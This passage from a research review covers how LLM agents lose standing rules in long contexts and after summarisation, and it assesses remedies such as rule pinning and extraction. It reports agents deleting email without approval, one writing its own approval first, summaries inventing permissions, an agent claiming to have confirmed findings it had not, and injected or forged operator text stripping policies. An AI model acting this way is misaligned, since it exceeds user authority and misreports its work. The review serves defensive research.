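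*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of spoken conversations, provides some support for this reading. It supplies the assistant's earlier replies, which have been checked to follow the user's constraints. With these replies in the history, models retained instructions at least as well in longer conversations as in shorter ones. Gamage proposes a similar test for the formatting rules, in which the agent would reach a late turn with no violations in its history.

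The scoring also makes requirements easier to satisfy than prohibitions. A report satisfies the incident-number rule if the number appears once, but a single bulleted line breaks the ban on bullet points. If each of 50 lines independently had a 2% chance of starting with a bullet, 64% of reports would break the ban. Gamage did not control for report length.

#### Tokens, turns and content

Token count predicted failures in Gamage's experiments better than turn number did, which fits the theory that added text dilutes attention to the policy. But Mistral's results with and without about 10,000 extra tokens of tool descriptions complicate this. At turn 5, adding the descriptions cut compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50%. At turns 10, 13 and 25, compliance was the same with and without them, and at turns 16 and 20 it was slightly higher with them. The volume of text can't be the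 main cause of Mistral's decline if this much extra text didn't lower compliance after the early turns.

The content of the text also mattered. In Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, the neutral descriptions did less damage than the cloud-tool descriptions, even though they were longer (an average of 620 tokens each, compared with 482). Gamage attributes 62% of the damage in Gemini, and all of it in Llama, to the content of the cloud-tool descriptions. This resembles the retrieval results, where similar text interferes much more than unrelated text. But Gamage did not track each rule separately for these two models, as he did for four others, so the comparison can't explain why models stopped following the bullet-point ban in particular.

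Gamage used formatting rules as stand-ins for rules like "never reveal a password", because a program can check them and safety training doesn't reinforce them. "Never use bullet points" has the same form as the password rule, but nobody has shown that models stop following the two at the same rate. Rules that training reinforces would probably last longer. "Don't delete anything until I confirm" may fall in between, since users often want email deleted.

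### Fifty turns with constraints from real users

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected constraints that people had given to chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns". They kept those that models usually break unless told to follow them, then simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models. On average, compliance fell by 26 percentage points between the first and last turns with one constraint, and by 38 with three. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best performer, lost at most 12 points with one constraint and 25 with three.

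Some of this loss may have occurred because the instructions were no longer visible. When a conversation outgrew a model's window, the software dropped the oldest turns, possibly including the constraint. Where constraints changed frequently, this problem did not arise because every constraint in force was at most 15 turns old, but average compliance still fell by 27 points.

In another condition, a new constraint replaced the old one every ten turns. Each time, compliance returned to about its level at the first turn, even at turn 41, so a long history did not stop the models from following a new instruction. Compliance then fell again, faster than it had at the start. As in Gamage's experiment, the models were continuing from their own mistakes, so the decline could be because the constraint was receding into the history or because the models had begun to treat replies that broke it as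 examples.

### Length without competition

In these conversations, longer contexts also contain more competing text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of length from that of competing text in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and put filler between the necessary facts at the start and the question at the end. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question exactly.

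Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without error when unrelated essays extended the input to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%.

The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, a model is given $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$, and has to find $x_3$. Without filler, it answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it correctly works out that $x_2$ is 100, then writes that it does not have the value of $x_2$.

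In the strictest version, the researchers masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it, and only the distance between the facts and the question changed. With 30,000 masked positions, Llama's accuracy in adding three variables from a list fell from 97% to 47%, and Mistral-7B's from 66% to 32%. The softmax theorems can't explain this drop, because masked tokens take no share of the attention. A more likely cause is that the training data had few examples of related text so far apart. Distance doesn't explain the whole effect of filler, though, because accuracy still fell by up to 20% when spaces came before the facts and the facts and question stayed together.

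A longer context can therefore hurt performance even without competing content. This may help explain why Gao and colleagues improved accuracy by shortening the context, largely regardless of which distractors they removed.

The larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With up to 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every addition problem, and Gemini improved on mathematical word problems. Claude lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, but its published results for two other tasks are identical at every length. This may be a copying error, so the Claude figures deserve little weight. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on the commercial models, so retrieval failures could have contributed to these models' losses.

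#### Reciting before solving

The results suggest a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant information, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt that contains only the recitation and the question. On mathematical word problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about collections of documents.

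The method depends on the model finding everything it needs, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. This is harder with standing instructions than with arithmetic. An agent asked to recite whatever is relevant to cleaning up an inbox might list the old newsletters but omit the rule about asking first. The rule would then be missing from the new prompt, just as if a bad summary had dropped it. Asking for "every rule still in force" should work better, though the experiments did not test this. Re-inserting the original wording would avoid relying on the model's recall.

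### Safety classifiers and refusals

Guard models, like agents with standing instructions, have to find the relevant passage without a question to guide them. *LongGuard* hid a short unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 classifier configurations at lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. The share of unsafe texts detected fell by 50 percentage points on average, while accuracy on safe texts fell by only 1.3 points, so the classifiers mostly erred by missing unsafe text. Detection fell from 84% to 69% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and from 86% to almost zero for WildGuard-7B, though 40% of WildGuard-7B's outputs at the greatest length were unreadable.

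To separate the effects of length and dilution, the researchers also filled whole texts with copies of the unsafe passage. As these texts got longer, detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% in the texts with harmless filler. Dilution was evidently the larger problem, but the control may understate the effect of length because thousands of words of repeated unsafe text give a classifier many more chances to detect it.

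An intervention on six of the classifiers also points to dilution. Giving them only the unsafe passage raised detection from 48% to 70%. Giving them an equal amount of filler instead lowered it to 24%, so shortening the input helped only if it kept the unsafe passage.

The same researchers recovered much of the loss by splitting the input into chunks of up to 512 words and flagging the whole text if any chunk looked unsafe. Across the six classifiers, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms rose from 65 to 82 out of 100 on the main benchmark. This works because a guard model can classify each chunk on its own. An agent's work can be split this way only if every piece includes the instruction.

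Models learn to refuse harmful requests in training, so they do not need an instruction in the window to do it. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on harmful and harmless tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding, and found that refusal rates still changed with length. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%. The abstract gives its final rate as roughly 10%, but the main text gives it as half the starting rate. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high, stable rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little until it neared the limit of its window.

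A change in the refusal rate is hard to interpret by itself. Grok scored zero on harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so fewer refusals did not mean that it carried out more harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, and its extra refusals may reflect confusion more than caution. Hadeliya and colleagues also found that some refusals came only after the agent had begun using its tools, and that this became more common with long padding, especially in Grok. For an instruction such as "do not delete anything", refusing one step late could be as bad as not refusing at all.

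Padding between the task description and the agent's work did more damage than padding before the description. For GPT-4.1-nano, the most harmful padding was a list of other tasks, and the least harmful was a passage from a novel.

### Why some instructions hold and others fail

Differences between models explain much of the disagreement. On the same script, Gemma 4 31B kept nearly every rule at turn 25, while Mistral Large 3 broke one of the rules four times out of five. Context length alone can't explain this difference. Training and architecture evidently matter a lot, although Gamage could not determine why Gemma kept following the rules.

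Whether a model keeps following an instruction seems to depend just as much on what the user asks for next. Kruthof had models write research proposals under strict constraints and then revise them over several turns. The user either wrote only "Continue." or asked for more novelty, a stronger design or an extra component. When the user asked for these improvements, the share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals that stretched or broke a constraint rose from 42% at the first turn to 79% at the second and 87% at the fifth. There was no similar jump with "Continue." For GPT-5.4, the share never exceeded 21%, even when the user asked for improvements.

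Length can't explain these failures, since the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's window and the models could still restate their constraints. Many of the failures were mild. A language model scored the proposals. Among those written under pressure that it marked down, 91% had stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. Human raters found outright violations in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

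Kruthof's models broke prohibitions less often than any other type of constraint, at 2.5%, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. This seems to contradict Gamage, but in both experiments the models tended to break the rules that the latest request made harder to follow. A request for "one more component" makes it harder to stay within a budget, and a long, clear incident report is harder to write without bullet points and code blocks. How hard the task makes a rule to follow may matter more than whether the rule is worded as a prohibition.

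Recent agent experiments show that models sometimes follow a visible rule even when the task tempts them to break it. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), no model crossed its stated limits while the full original context was in place, although the forbidden action was available throughout. In Wang and colleagues' laboratory inbox, gpt-oss-120b deleted nothing before compaction, in sessions of about 100,000 tokens. This is the closest controlled test of the rule Yue gave her agent, but no message urged the agent to continue before compaction.

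The same model did much worse in the multiple-choice test described earlier, where it followed a rule far less often when the rule appeared at the start of a long history than at the end. In the inbox, the instruction was part of the agent's task, so almost everything the agent read was a reason to consult it. In the multiple-choice test, the rule came before a long session about other things, and the request it applied to came without warning. A model may therefore be more likely to follow a rule about deletion during an inbox clean-up than during an unrelated job that requires deleting a file hours into the session.

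## Instructions lost when the context is summarised

Compaction can permanently remove an instruction from the context, so later steps can't reread it as they could if the model had only ignored it. Measured losses range from a few percent of rules to nearly all of them, depending on which model writes the summary, how long the history is and what kind of rule it is.

### When compaction runs and what the summary is for

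An agent framework is the software that calls the model, runs its tools and stores the history. It starts compaction when the history fills a set fraction of the context window. The UK AI Security Institute's guide *Compaction* gives a default of 90% for its Inspect framework, so with a 128,000-token window, compaction would start at about 115,000 tokens. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) put the usual range at 90% to 95% in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

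Many frameworks keep the last few turns word for word and summarise only the older ones. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes this option. Keeping recent turns intact protects the current step, but not an instruction from the start of the session. Anthropic also lets developers write their own summarising prompt for cases where the default summary loses something. OpenAI returns the compacted history as an encrypted item, so developers have to test the agent's behaviour to find out whether a rule survived.

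*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the session will need later. The Anthropic prompt that Wang and colleagues tested asks for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." and does not mention rules, which steers the prediction towards unfinished work. Salle and colleagues think rules drop out first because an agent can continue without them, though not correctly, but cannot continue without its next step.

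This explanation is incomplete, because some prompts do include a heading for rules. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has one for constraints and preferences, but models given this prompt still left rules out. To fill it in, the summariser has to find one sentence in a history of perhaps 100,000 tokens, without a question to help locate it. Models had the same difficulty with instructions that were still in the context but that nobody mentioned again.

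### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues built a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and gave gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read, delete and send email. They asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The software did not block deletions. Whenever the agent stopped calling tools, before or after compaction, a scripted message told it to keep going, but no message ever approved a deletion.

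Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarised it using the Pi prompt, and the agent resumed from the summary. The researchers produced 20 summaries this way and continued from each with five wordings of "keep going", which gave 100 sessions. They then repeated the 100 sessions with the rule restated in the first message after the summary.

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
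|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

In one session, the summary had changed the agent's job from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten emails. Overall, 15 of the 20 summaries lacked the rule, and 28 of the 30 sessions in which emails were deleted had resumed from one of those 15.

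Five sessions shared each summary, so the 30 sessions with deletions could come from as few as seven summaries. No sessions continued past 100,000 tokens with the full history, so some deletions might have happened late in a session even without a summary. But nearly all the deletions followed a summary that left out the rule, so losing the rule is the most likely cause.

The 13 sessions with the restated rule are harder to explain by lost text, because the rule was in the user's latest message. In one, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. Restating the rule did not change the summary's description of the task, which may have kept leading the agent to delete emails. Restating the rule cut the failures by more than half, but the agent, which could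 delete email without a separate check, remained unreliable.

### How often a summary keeps a rule

The inbox experiment tested one rule, but Wang and colleagues wrote 15 and inserted each one into the first user message of 150 long histories. The histories were split equally among tool-using agent sessions, research sessions and chats, and each contained about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. Two of the compaction methods do not use a summary. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other, LLMLingua-2, deletes the tokens it scores as least important.

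| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
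| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline figure is an average retention of 17%, which matches the plain average of these 24 results. That average is a poor guide to how any particular system will perform. Summaries by open models retain 9% on average, and those by GPT-5.4-mini retain 50%. With the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in research sessions but only 6.7% in chats.

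The chats are the least realistic histories because each one joins about 128 separate conversations, so a rule in the first message had to be retained through over a hundred changes of conversation. In all 150 histories, the researchers inserted the rules into recorded sessions, so the assistant's replies take no account of them. If a user asks for bullet points only and the next hundred replies are in paragraphs, a summariser might reasonably treat the rule as lapsed. The inbox experiment avoids this problem because the agent had the rule in its context while it worked, but most of the summaries still omitted the rule.

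The 126 constraints from GitHub issues also avoid it. None of the open-model or non-summary methods tested kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping only the last five turns retained 17.5%, compared with almost nothing in the artificial histories. Agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked, which could leave a copy within the last five turns.

#### Length, position and wording

In the tool-using sessions, retention reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and fell as the history grew. The summaries barely grew with the history. Those by gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt averaged 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one, so the compression ratio was about eight times as high for the longer history.

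A shortage of space doesn't explain the losses, though, because the rule's position made a large difference. These are the retention rates for gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt in tool-using sessions:

| Position of the rule | 100,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 36% | 59% |
| Middle user message | 57% | 70% |
| Last user message | 80% | 81% |

The summarising prompt comes at the end of the history. Halving the history brings an early rule much closer to that prompt but hardly moves a late one, and the gains are larger for early rules. Wang and colleagues conclude that distance from the prompt causes the effect.

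In these systems, a language model writes the summary, and it left out the rule even though the rule was in its window. Such an omission becomes permanent once the summary replaces the original. This complicates the view that models keep whatever stays in the window and that other software causes the losses.

Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive summarisation. In the same setting, opening the rule with "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38%. Opening it with "For the rest of this session" raised retention to 36%, and using both phrases gave 37%. Repeating the rule up to about ten times also helped, with little further gain after 30 repetitions.

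Telling the summariser to preserve every session-level rule also helped. In the chats, it raised the share of rules kept from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The summaries still lost more than 60% of the rules, whereas a separate program that collected rules as the user stated them kept over 90%.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

Chen tested what agents do after losing a rule. Each of nine scenarios states a policy, adds a stretch of routine work, and ends with a request that breaks the policy if carried out in the obvious way. Chen ran seven models through every scenario three times under each of seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in total. Violations rose from 0% to 30% overall after compaction, but the rate varied widely between models. It was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for GLM-5.1.

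The main judge scored 405 compacted contexts, from both stress tests and ordinary compaction. Agents broke the policy in none of the 90 contexts that kept it and in 38% of the 315 that lost it. To check that the missing text was the cause, Chen edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the policy 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the same summary included it. It also never broke the policy with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, which rules out length as the cause at that scale but not in sessions of 100,000 tokens.

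#### Which model wrote the summary

In ordinary use, the same model often writes the summary and then acts on it. To separate these roles, Chen had each of three models act on its own summaries and on those written by the other two. The table gives the share of requests on which the agent broke the policy, with 15 episodes per cell.

| Author of the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
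|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came largely from its own summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's, it broke the policy about half the time. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore cause a seemingly reliable agent to start breaking its policy.

The table shows that violations depend on both the summariser and the agent, although Chen concludes that they depend only on the summariser. With DeepSeek's summaries, the DeepSeek agent broke the policy almost three times as often as the Claude agent. Once a rule is missing from the context, the result depends on what the agent does by default.

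#### Company policies and ordinary safety norms

The agent's defaults also explain why the type of rule matters so much. Five of the nine policies were arbitrary company rules, and compaction raised violations of them by an average of 50 percentage points. The rise was 62 points for a ban on emailing outsiders, 67 for a rule to write only in English and 43 for a $100 spending limit. The other four policies were safety norms, and violations of them rose by an average of 6 points. The rise was 14 points for destroying production data, 10 for reading a secret access key and zero for switching off audit logging.

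Models learn in training to refuse some requests, so losing a written rule against those requests has little effect. But a company's own rules usually exist only in the context, as do user instructions such as "Ask me before deleting anything".

The effect on violations also depended on where the policy was. Violations did not rise when it was in the system message, which the framework did not compact. They rose by 50 points when it was a user's standing instruction, 45 when it was a stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool.

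#### How short the summary is

Chen also varied the summary's word limit. At 300 words, 88% of policies survived and agents broke the policy 7% of the time. At 15 words, 23% survived and agents broke the policy 28% of the time. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the violation rate rose from 20% to 65%.

The main experiment used a tight limit so that the summary couldn't just copy the history. Most summaries in the study by Wang and colleagues were 300 to 900 tokens long, closer to the generous end of this range. One ordinary compaction of such a short session would therefore probably cause fewer violations than the headline 30%. But long sessions are compacted repeatedly, and in Chen's tests the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

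### Why task scores hide the loss

Salle and colleagues studied agents carrying out long tasks in full, using models at or near the frontier in early 2026. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent has to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. A judge checked the summary from each compaction for these rules. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

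| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that drops out rarely returns. Part of the rise may also come from changes in which models are averaged. With the earliest trigger, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run across the benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so the averages for late compactions come mostly from the models that lose the most rules. The judge seems reliable. Its labels agreed well with a human's on 110 summaries, and most of its errors were missing rules that it counted as present.

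Task scores barely reflected this. When the researchers lowered the compaction trigger from 380,000 tokens to 160,000, GPT-5.4's average rose from 2 compactions per run to 15, but its scores and those of Claude Opus 4.6 stayed about the same. However, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a benchmark for replicating research papers fell from about 0.60 with late compaction to 0.38 with the earliest.

Benchmarks of this kind don't reveal the loss because their goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work is saved on disk. After compaction, the agent can reread its code to see what remains to be done, but the instruction to stay off the internet is not in any file. The tests check only whether the program works, not how the agent built it.

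When Salle and colleagues gave rule-breaking runs a score of zero, scores declined with more compactions. Runs without compaction scored 0.03 below the average for their task, and runs with 32 or more compactions scored 0.28 below it. Without this penalty, scores stayed within 0.07 of the average. Longer runs also give an agent more opportunities to break a rule, so compaction may not have caused the decline.

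#### Rules in real sessions

The same researchers examined 44 real sessions from Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, far more than the 17% average in the artificial histories. More than a third of the constraints described features to build.

The type of constraint made a large difference here too. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the feature requirements, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change. A second judge found more losses overall (24.5% instead of 19%) but the same gap between types. An agent can often recover a requested feature from its code or plans, whereas an obeyed instruction such as "don't touch the login page" leaves no trace in the files.

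The link between losing a rule and breaking it was much weaker than in Chen's experiment. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). On ProgramBench, they broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases and a preserved one in 0.3%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. In ten of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before any compaction.

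These results probably differ from Chen's because of what happens after compaction. All of his scenarios end with a request to do the forbidden thing, whereas half of the dropped constraints in the real sessions never became relevant again. His 30% therefore estimates the risk when a forbidden action is the natural next step, as it almost always is for an agent clearing out an inbox.

The evidence on long tasks is also limited. The figures for missing rules come from three programs, and the researchers forced the models with million-token windows to compact when those windows were 16% to 38% full. With a normal trigger, these models would rarely have compacted on the same tasks. But each compaction would have covered far more text, and Wang and colleagues found that models lose more rules when the history is longer.

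### Whether a bad summary is worse than none

DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke Chen's policies in 16 of 27 episodes (59%) after compaction, compared with 10 of 27 (37%) when it had never seen them. Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden task look routine while leaving out the rule against it, but chance could also produce a difference of this size. On average across all seven models, agents broke the policies less often after compaction than when they had never seen them.

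Kwon's *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) makes a stronger case that a faulty memory can be worse than an empty one, though for facts rather than rules. In one session, a model adding up a shopping bill accepts a wrong figure for the pens and gets a wrong total of $55. A new session then begins with only a short note from the first, and the user says that the subtotal for the pens is wrong. If the note contains only the wrong total, the model can't recompute the bill. Llama-3.1-8B and Grok 4.3 always declined to answer when the note was blank, but when it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 57%. When the note kept the quantities and prices instead, they recovered the right total at least 99% of the time.

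The harm depended on the model and on whether it had to give an answer. Four of the eight models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, declined to answer with either a faulty or a blank note. But when they had to fill in a number, as many software tools require, they repeated the old wrong total from the faulty note 72% to 100% of the time. With a blank note, their forced guesses were also wrong but never matched that total. On a customer-service benchmark, Kwon did not find that a faulty note was worse than a blank one, because weaker models took wrong actions even with a blank note.

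A model may notice that a price is missing from a summary and decline to answer, but nothing prompts an agent to look for a rule it doesn't know about. Losing a standing instruction is therefore more like adding something false to the summary, such as an approval the user never gave.

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), roughly 4% to 7% of the summaries written with the default prompt, depending on the model, included a permission or rule that the history did not support. Agents rarely took an unauthorised action because of an unsupported permission, but they stopped asking for confirmation. No agent asked in 40 runs from such summaries, while agents asked in 23 of 40 after the researchers wrote the true permission into the summary.

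*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed agent runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary, and 22 of those entries had no support in the earlier tool outputs. Because the analysis covers only failed runs, it can't show how often unsupported entries do no harm.

Agents can also mistake a summary's claims for their own findings. Woolford and Suzuki replayed a coding session in which the agent, running on a 27-billion-parameter model, had settled on a solution just before compaction. The agent kept to that solution in all 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of 35 with the default summary. The summariser had not seen the agent's private reasoning, and in every summary it reported an open line of enquiry as a finding that the approach wouldn't work. In some runs, the agent then wrote that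 it had confirmed this itself. This is a single case, chosen because compaction had already gone wrong in it, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

The summary that changed the agent's task from suggesting deletions to deleting emails had the same kind of fault. It left out the user's rule and added an instruction the user had never given. Without a summary, an agent told to "keep going" would have had nothing to continue and would probably have asked what to do.

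## Keeping the instruction's text in the window by design

Agent software can store a standing instruction separately and copy its exact words into the context before every step, so it doesn't have to rely on a summary to preserve the instruction.

### What has to reach the model

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls the required property policy-carriage integrity. Before each step, the software assembles a prompt from rules, history, tool descriptions and the latest request. The property holds if every applicable rule is in that prompt, permits nothing that its original version forbids, and still covers the same people, objects and conditions.

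Suppose a trusted rule forbids an agent to delete a project's release files unless a verification step has succeeded. The rule can fail to reach the model in three ways:

- **Eviction:** the rule is missing from the prompt.
- **Weakening:** a summary turns the rule into "clean up files when appropriate", which permits deletions that the original forbids.
- **Misbinding:** the wording survives but now refers to something else. A rule about "this repository" changes its meaning when the agent moves on to another repository, so Santos-Grueiro recommends fixed identifiers instead of pronouns.

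A summary that makes the rule stricter doesn't violate the property, but it can stop the agent from doing permitted work.

The software has to choose the applicable rules before it knows what the model will do. It therefore includes every rule that could apply to any available action:

$$A^+ = \bigcup_{\alpha \in C} \text{rules}(\alpha)$$

where $C$ is the set of actions that the agent's tools allow for the current request. If those actions include both deleting and sending email, the agent needs the rules for both.

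### When the rules do not fit

The space for rules and history is smaller than the advertised context window. Santos-Grueiro defines the effective budget as

$$B_{\text{effective}} = W - T_{\text{overhead}} - T_{\text{output}}$$

where $W$ is the window, $T_{\text{overhead}}$ covers the system text, tool descriptions and latest request, and $T_{\text{output}}$ is the space reserved for the model's answer. After the software sets aside room for the rules, the remaining budget is $B_{\text{data}}$. The pressure on it is

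$$\rho = \frac{T_{\text{data}}}{B_{\text{data}}}$$

where $T_{\text{data}}$ is the amount of history and other material competing for that space.

For example, a window of 128,000 tokens with 16,000 tokens of overhead and 12,000 reserved for output has an effective budget of 100,000. If the rules need 2,000 tokens, 98,000 remain for everything else. A history of 147,000 tokens then gives a pressure of 1.5, so the software has to remove at least 49,000 tokens. If it treats an early rule as ordinary history and deletes the oldest text first, the rule will be among the first text deleted. If it has reserved space for the rule, it removes only other material.

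The rules can also be too long for the space reserved for them, as when the developer has reserved 50,000 tokens and the company handbook contains 79,000. Santos-Grueiro argues that the software should then stop, ask for more space or split the task, because calling the model with only some of the rules would hide the problem.

He tested this requirement in 48 simulated cases. Software that copied the applicable rules as best it could called the model with an incomplete set in 25 cases. With some extra space, this fell to 20. When the software first checked whether the full set fitted, it stopped in those 25 cases instead of continuing with rules missing. When it had to copy every stored rule, applicable or not, it stopped in all 48 cases, including 23 in which the applicable rules would have fitted. A more elaborate design with structured rule records was no safer than exact copying with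 the check.

### Replaying histories under pressure

Santos-Grueiro also compared ways of assembling the prompt on 25 synthetic histories. Cutting off old text and keeping a rolling summary each preserved the rules when everything fitted, but each failed in 7 of 10 cases of moderate overflow and in all 10 cases of severe overflow. Exact copying kept every rule in all 25 histories.

He then replayed recorded sessions from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, with artificially tight budgets. One AutoGen setting always preserved a rule in the system message, but it preserved the same rule in ordinary history only 15% of the time at a pressure of 0.5, and never at 0.75 or above. OpenHands preserved such a rule until the pressure reached 1, then dropped or weakened it, depending on the setting.

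These results follow almost directly from the software's design, because a program that never deletes the system message will keep a rule placed there. They don't show how often rules disappear in practice. In the original recordings, the pressure never exceeded 0.113.

### Finding the rules to protect

Exact copying protects only the rules that someone has put in the store. A developer can enter a company policy in advance, but a user may state a rule halfway through a chat. Wang and colleagues built an extractor to catch such rules. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each new user message for an instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If it finds one, the software adds the instruction to a list, which it inserts after the summary at each compaction.

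The extractor's task is much easier than a summariser's because it reads one user message at a time instead of 100,000 tokens. It also takes rules only from the user's messages, so an email or web page can't add one directly. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also recommends extracting rules from trusted messages before untrusted material enters the context.

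| Sessions | Rules the extractor found | Compliance with summary alone | Compliance with full history | Compliance with summary and extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 93.7% | 54.4% | 65.1% | 96.2% |
| Research | 95.1% | 53.7% | 70.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 90.3% | 53.9% | 59.2% | 93.4% |

The model complied much more often when given the extracted rules than when given the full history, probably because the list of rules came immediately before the test question. The compliance figures therefore apply to the first request after compaction, and compliance may be lower once more text follows the list.

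The extractor was weakest on rules about actions, such as "show me the draft before sending". It found 88.2% of these overall and 82.7% in chats. Even the overall miss rate, about one in eight, is far too high for a guarantee about deletions. Software could show users the stored list and ask them to correct it. This would also help with withdrawn rules, since the extractor has no step for removing them.

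### Putting the text back after compaction

Chen tested a similar remedy, called Constraint Pinning, which re-inserts the exact policy after every compaction. With pinning, agents broke the policy in none of 189 episodes across seven models, whereas they broke it in 30% of episodes after ordinary compaction. The policy took about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make agents overly cautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing someone inside the company, compared with 90% when the policy was in an uncompacted history.

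Storing the policy separately from the text being summarised also helps against attacks, because that copy survives whatever the summariser leaves out. In Chen's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the policy 65% of the time when a document contained an instruction for the summariser to drop policy notes to save space. Chen found no violations with pinning, but tested it only against simpler attacks of this kind.

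Pinning did fail when the recent context included a forged message that claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned policies. Agents then broke the policy in 17% of 60 episodes. With an added statement that conversation and tool content could not override the policy, the rate was 10%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model receives both the genuine policy and the forged update as text and cannot reliably identify who wrote them. Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel for changing policies, one that text in the context can't imitate.

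Placing the policy in the system message worked as well as pinning in a direct comparison. Agents broke no policies with either method, while unprotected agents broke them about 40% of the time. But normally only the developer controls the system message. If a user states a rule during the session, the software would have to copy it there, which is another form of pinning. Keeping the oldest message also prevented violations in Chen's tests, but only because that message contained the policy, so this method would not have protected a rule stated halfway through.

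### Reminders before compliance falls

A rule can lose influence long before compaction, so some researchers propose re-inserting it on a schedule. Gamage recommends doing so at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, but did not test these intervals. They come from each model's Safe Turn Depth, by which point compliance has already fallen to half.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested repeated reminders, though for personas rather than rules. On one scale, scores fell by about 5 points in intervals without a reminder. In intervals with one, they fell by 0.55 points or rose by 0.82, depending on the type of reminder. The intervals without a reminder include the first part of each conversation, when scores may have been falling anyway. Increasing the number of reminders from three to five improved the overall trend only slightly.

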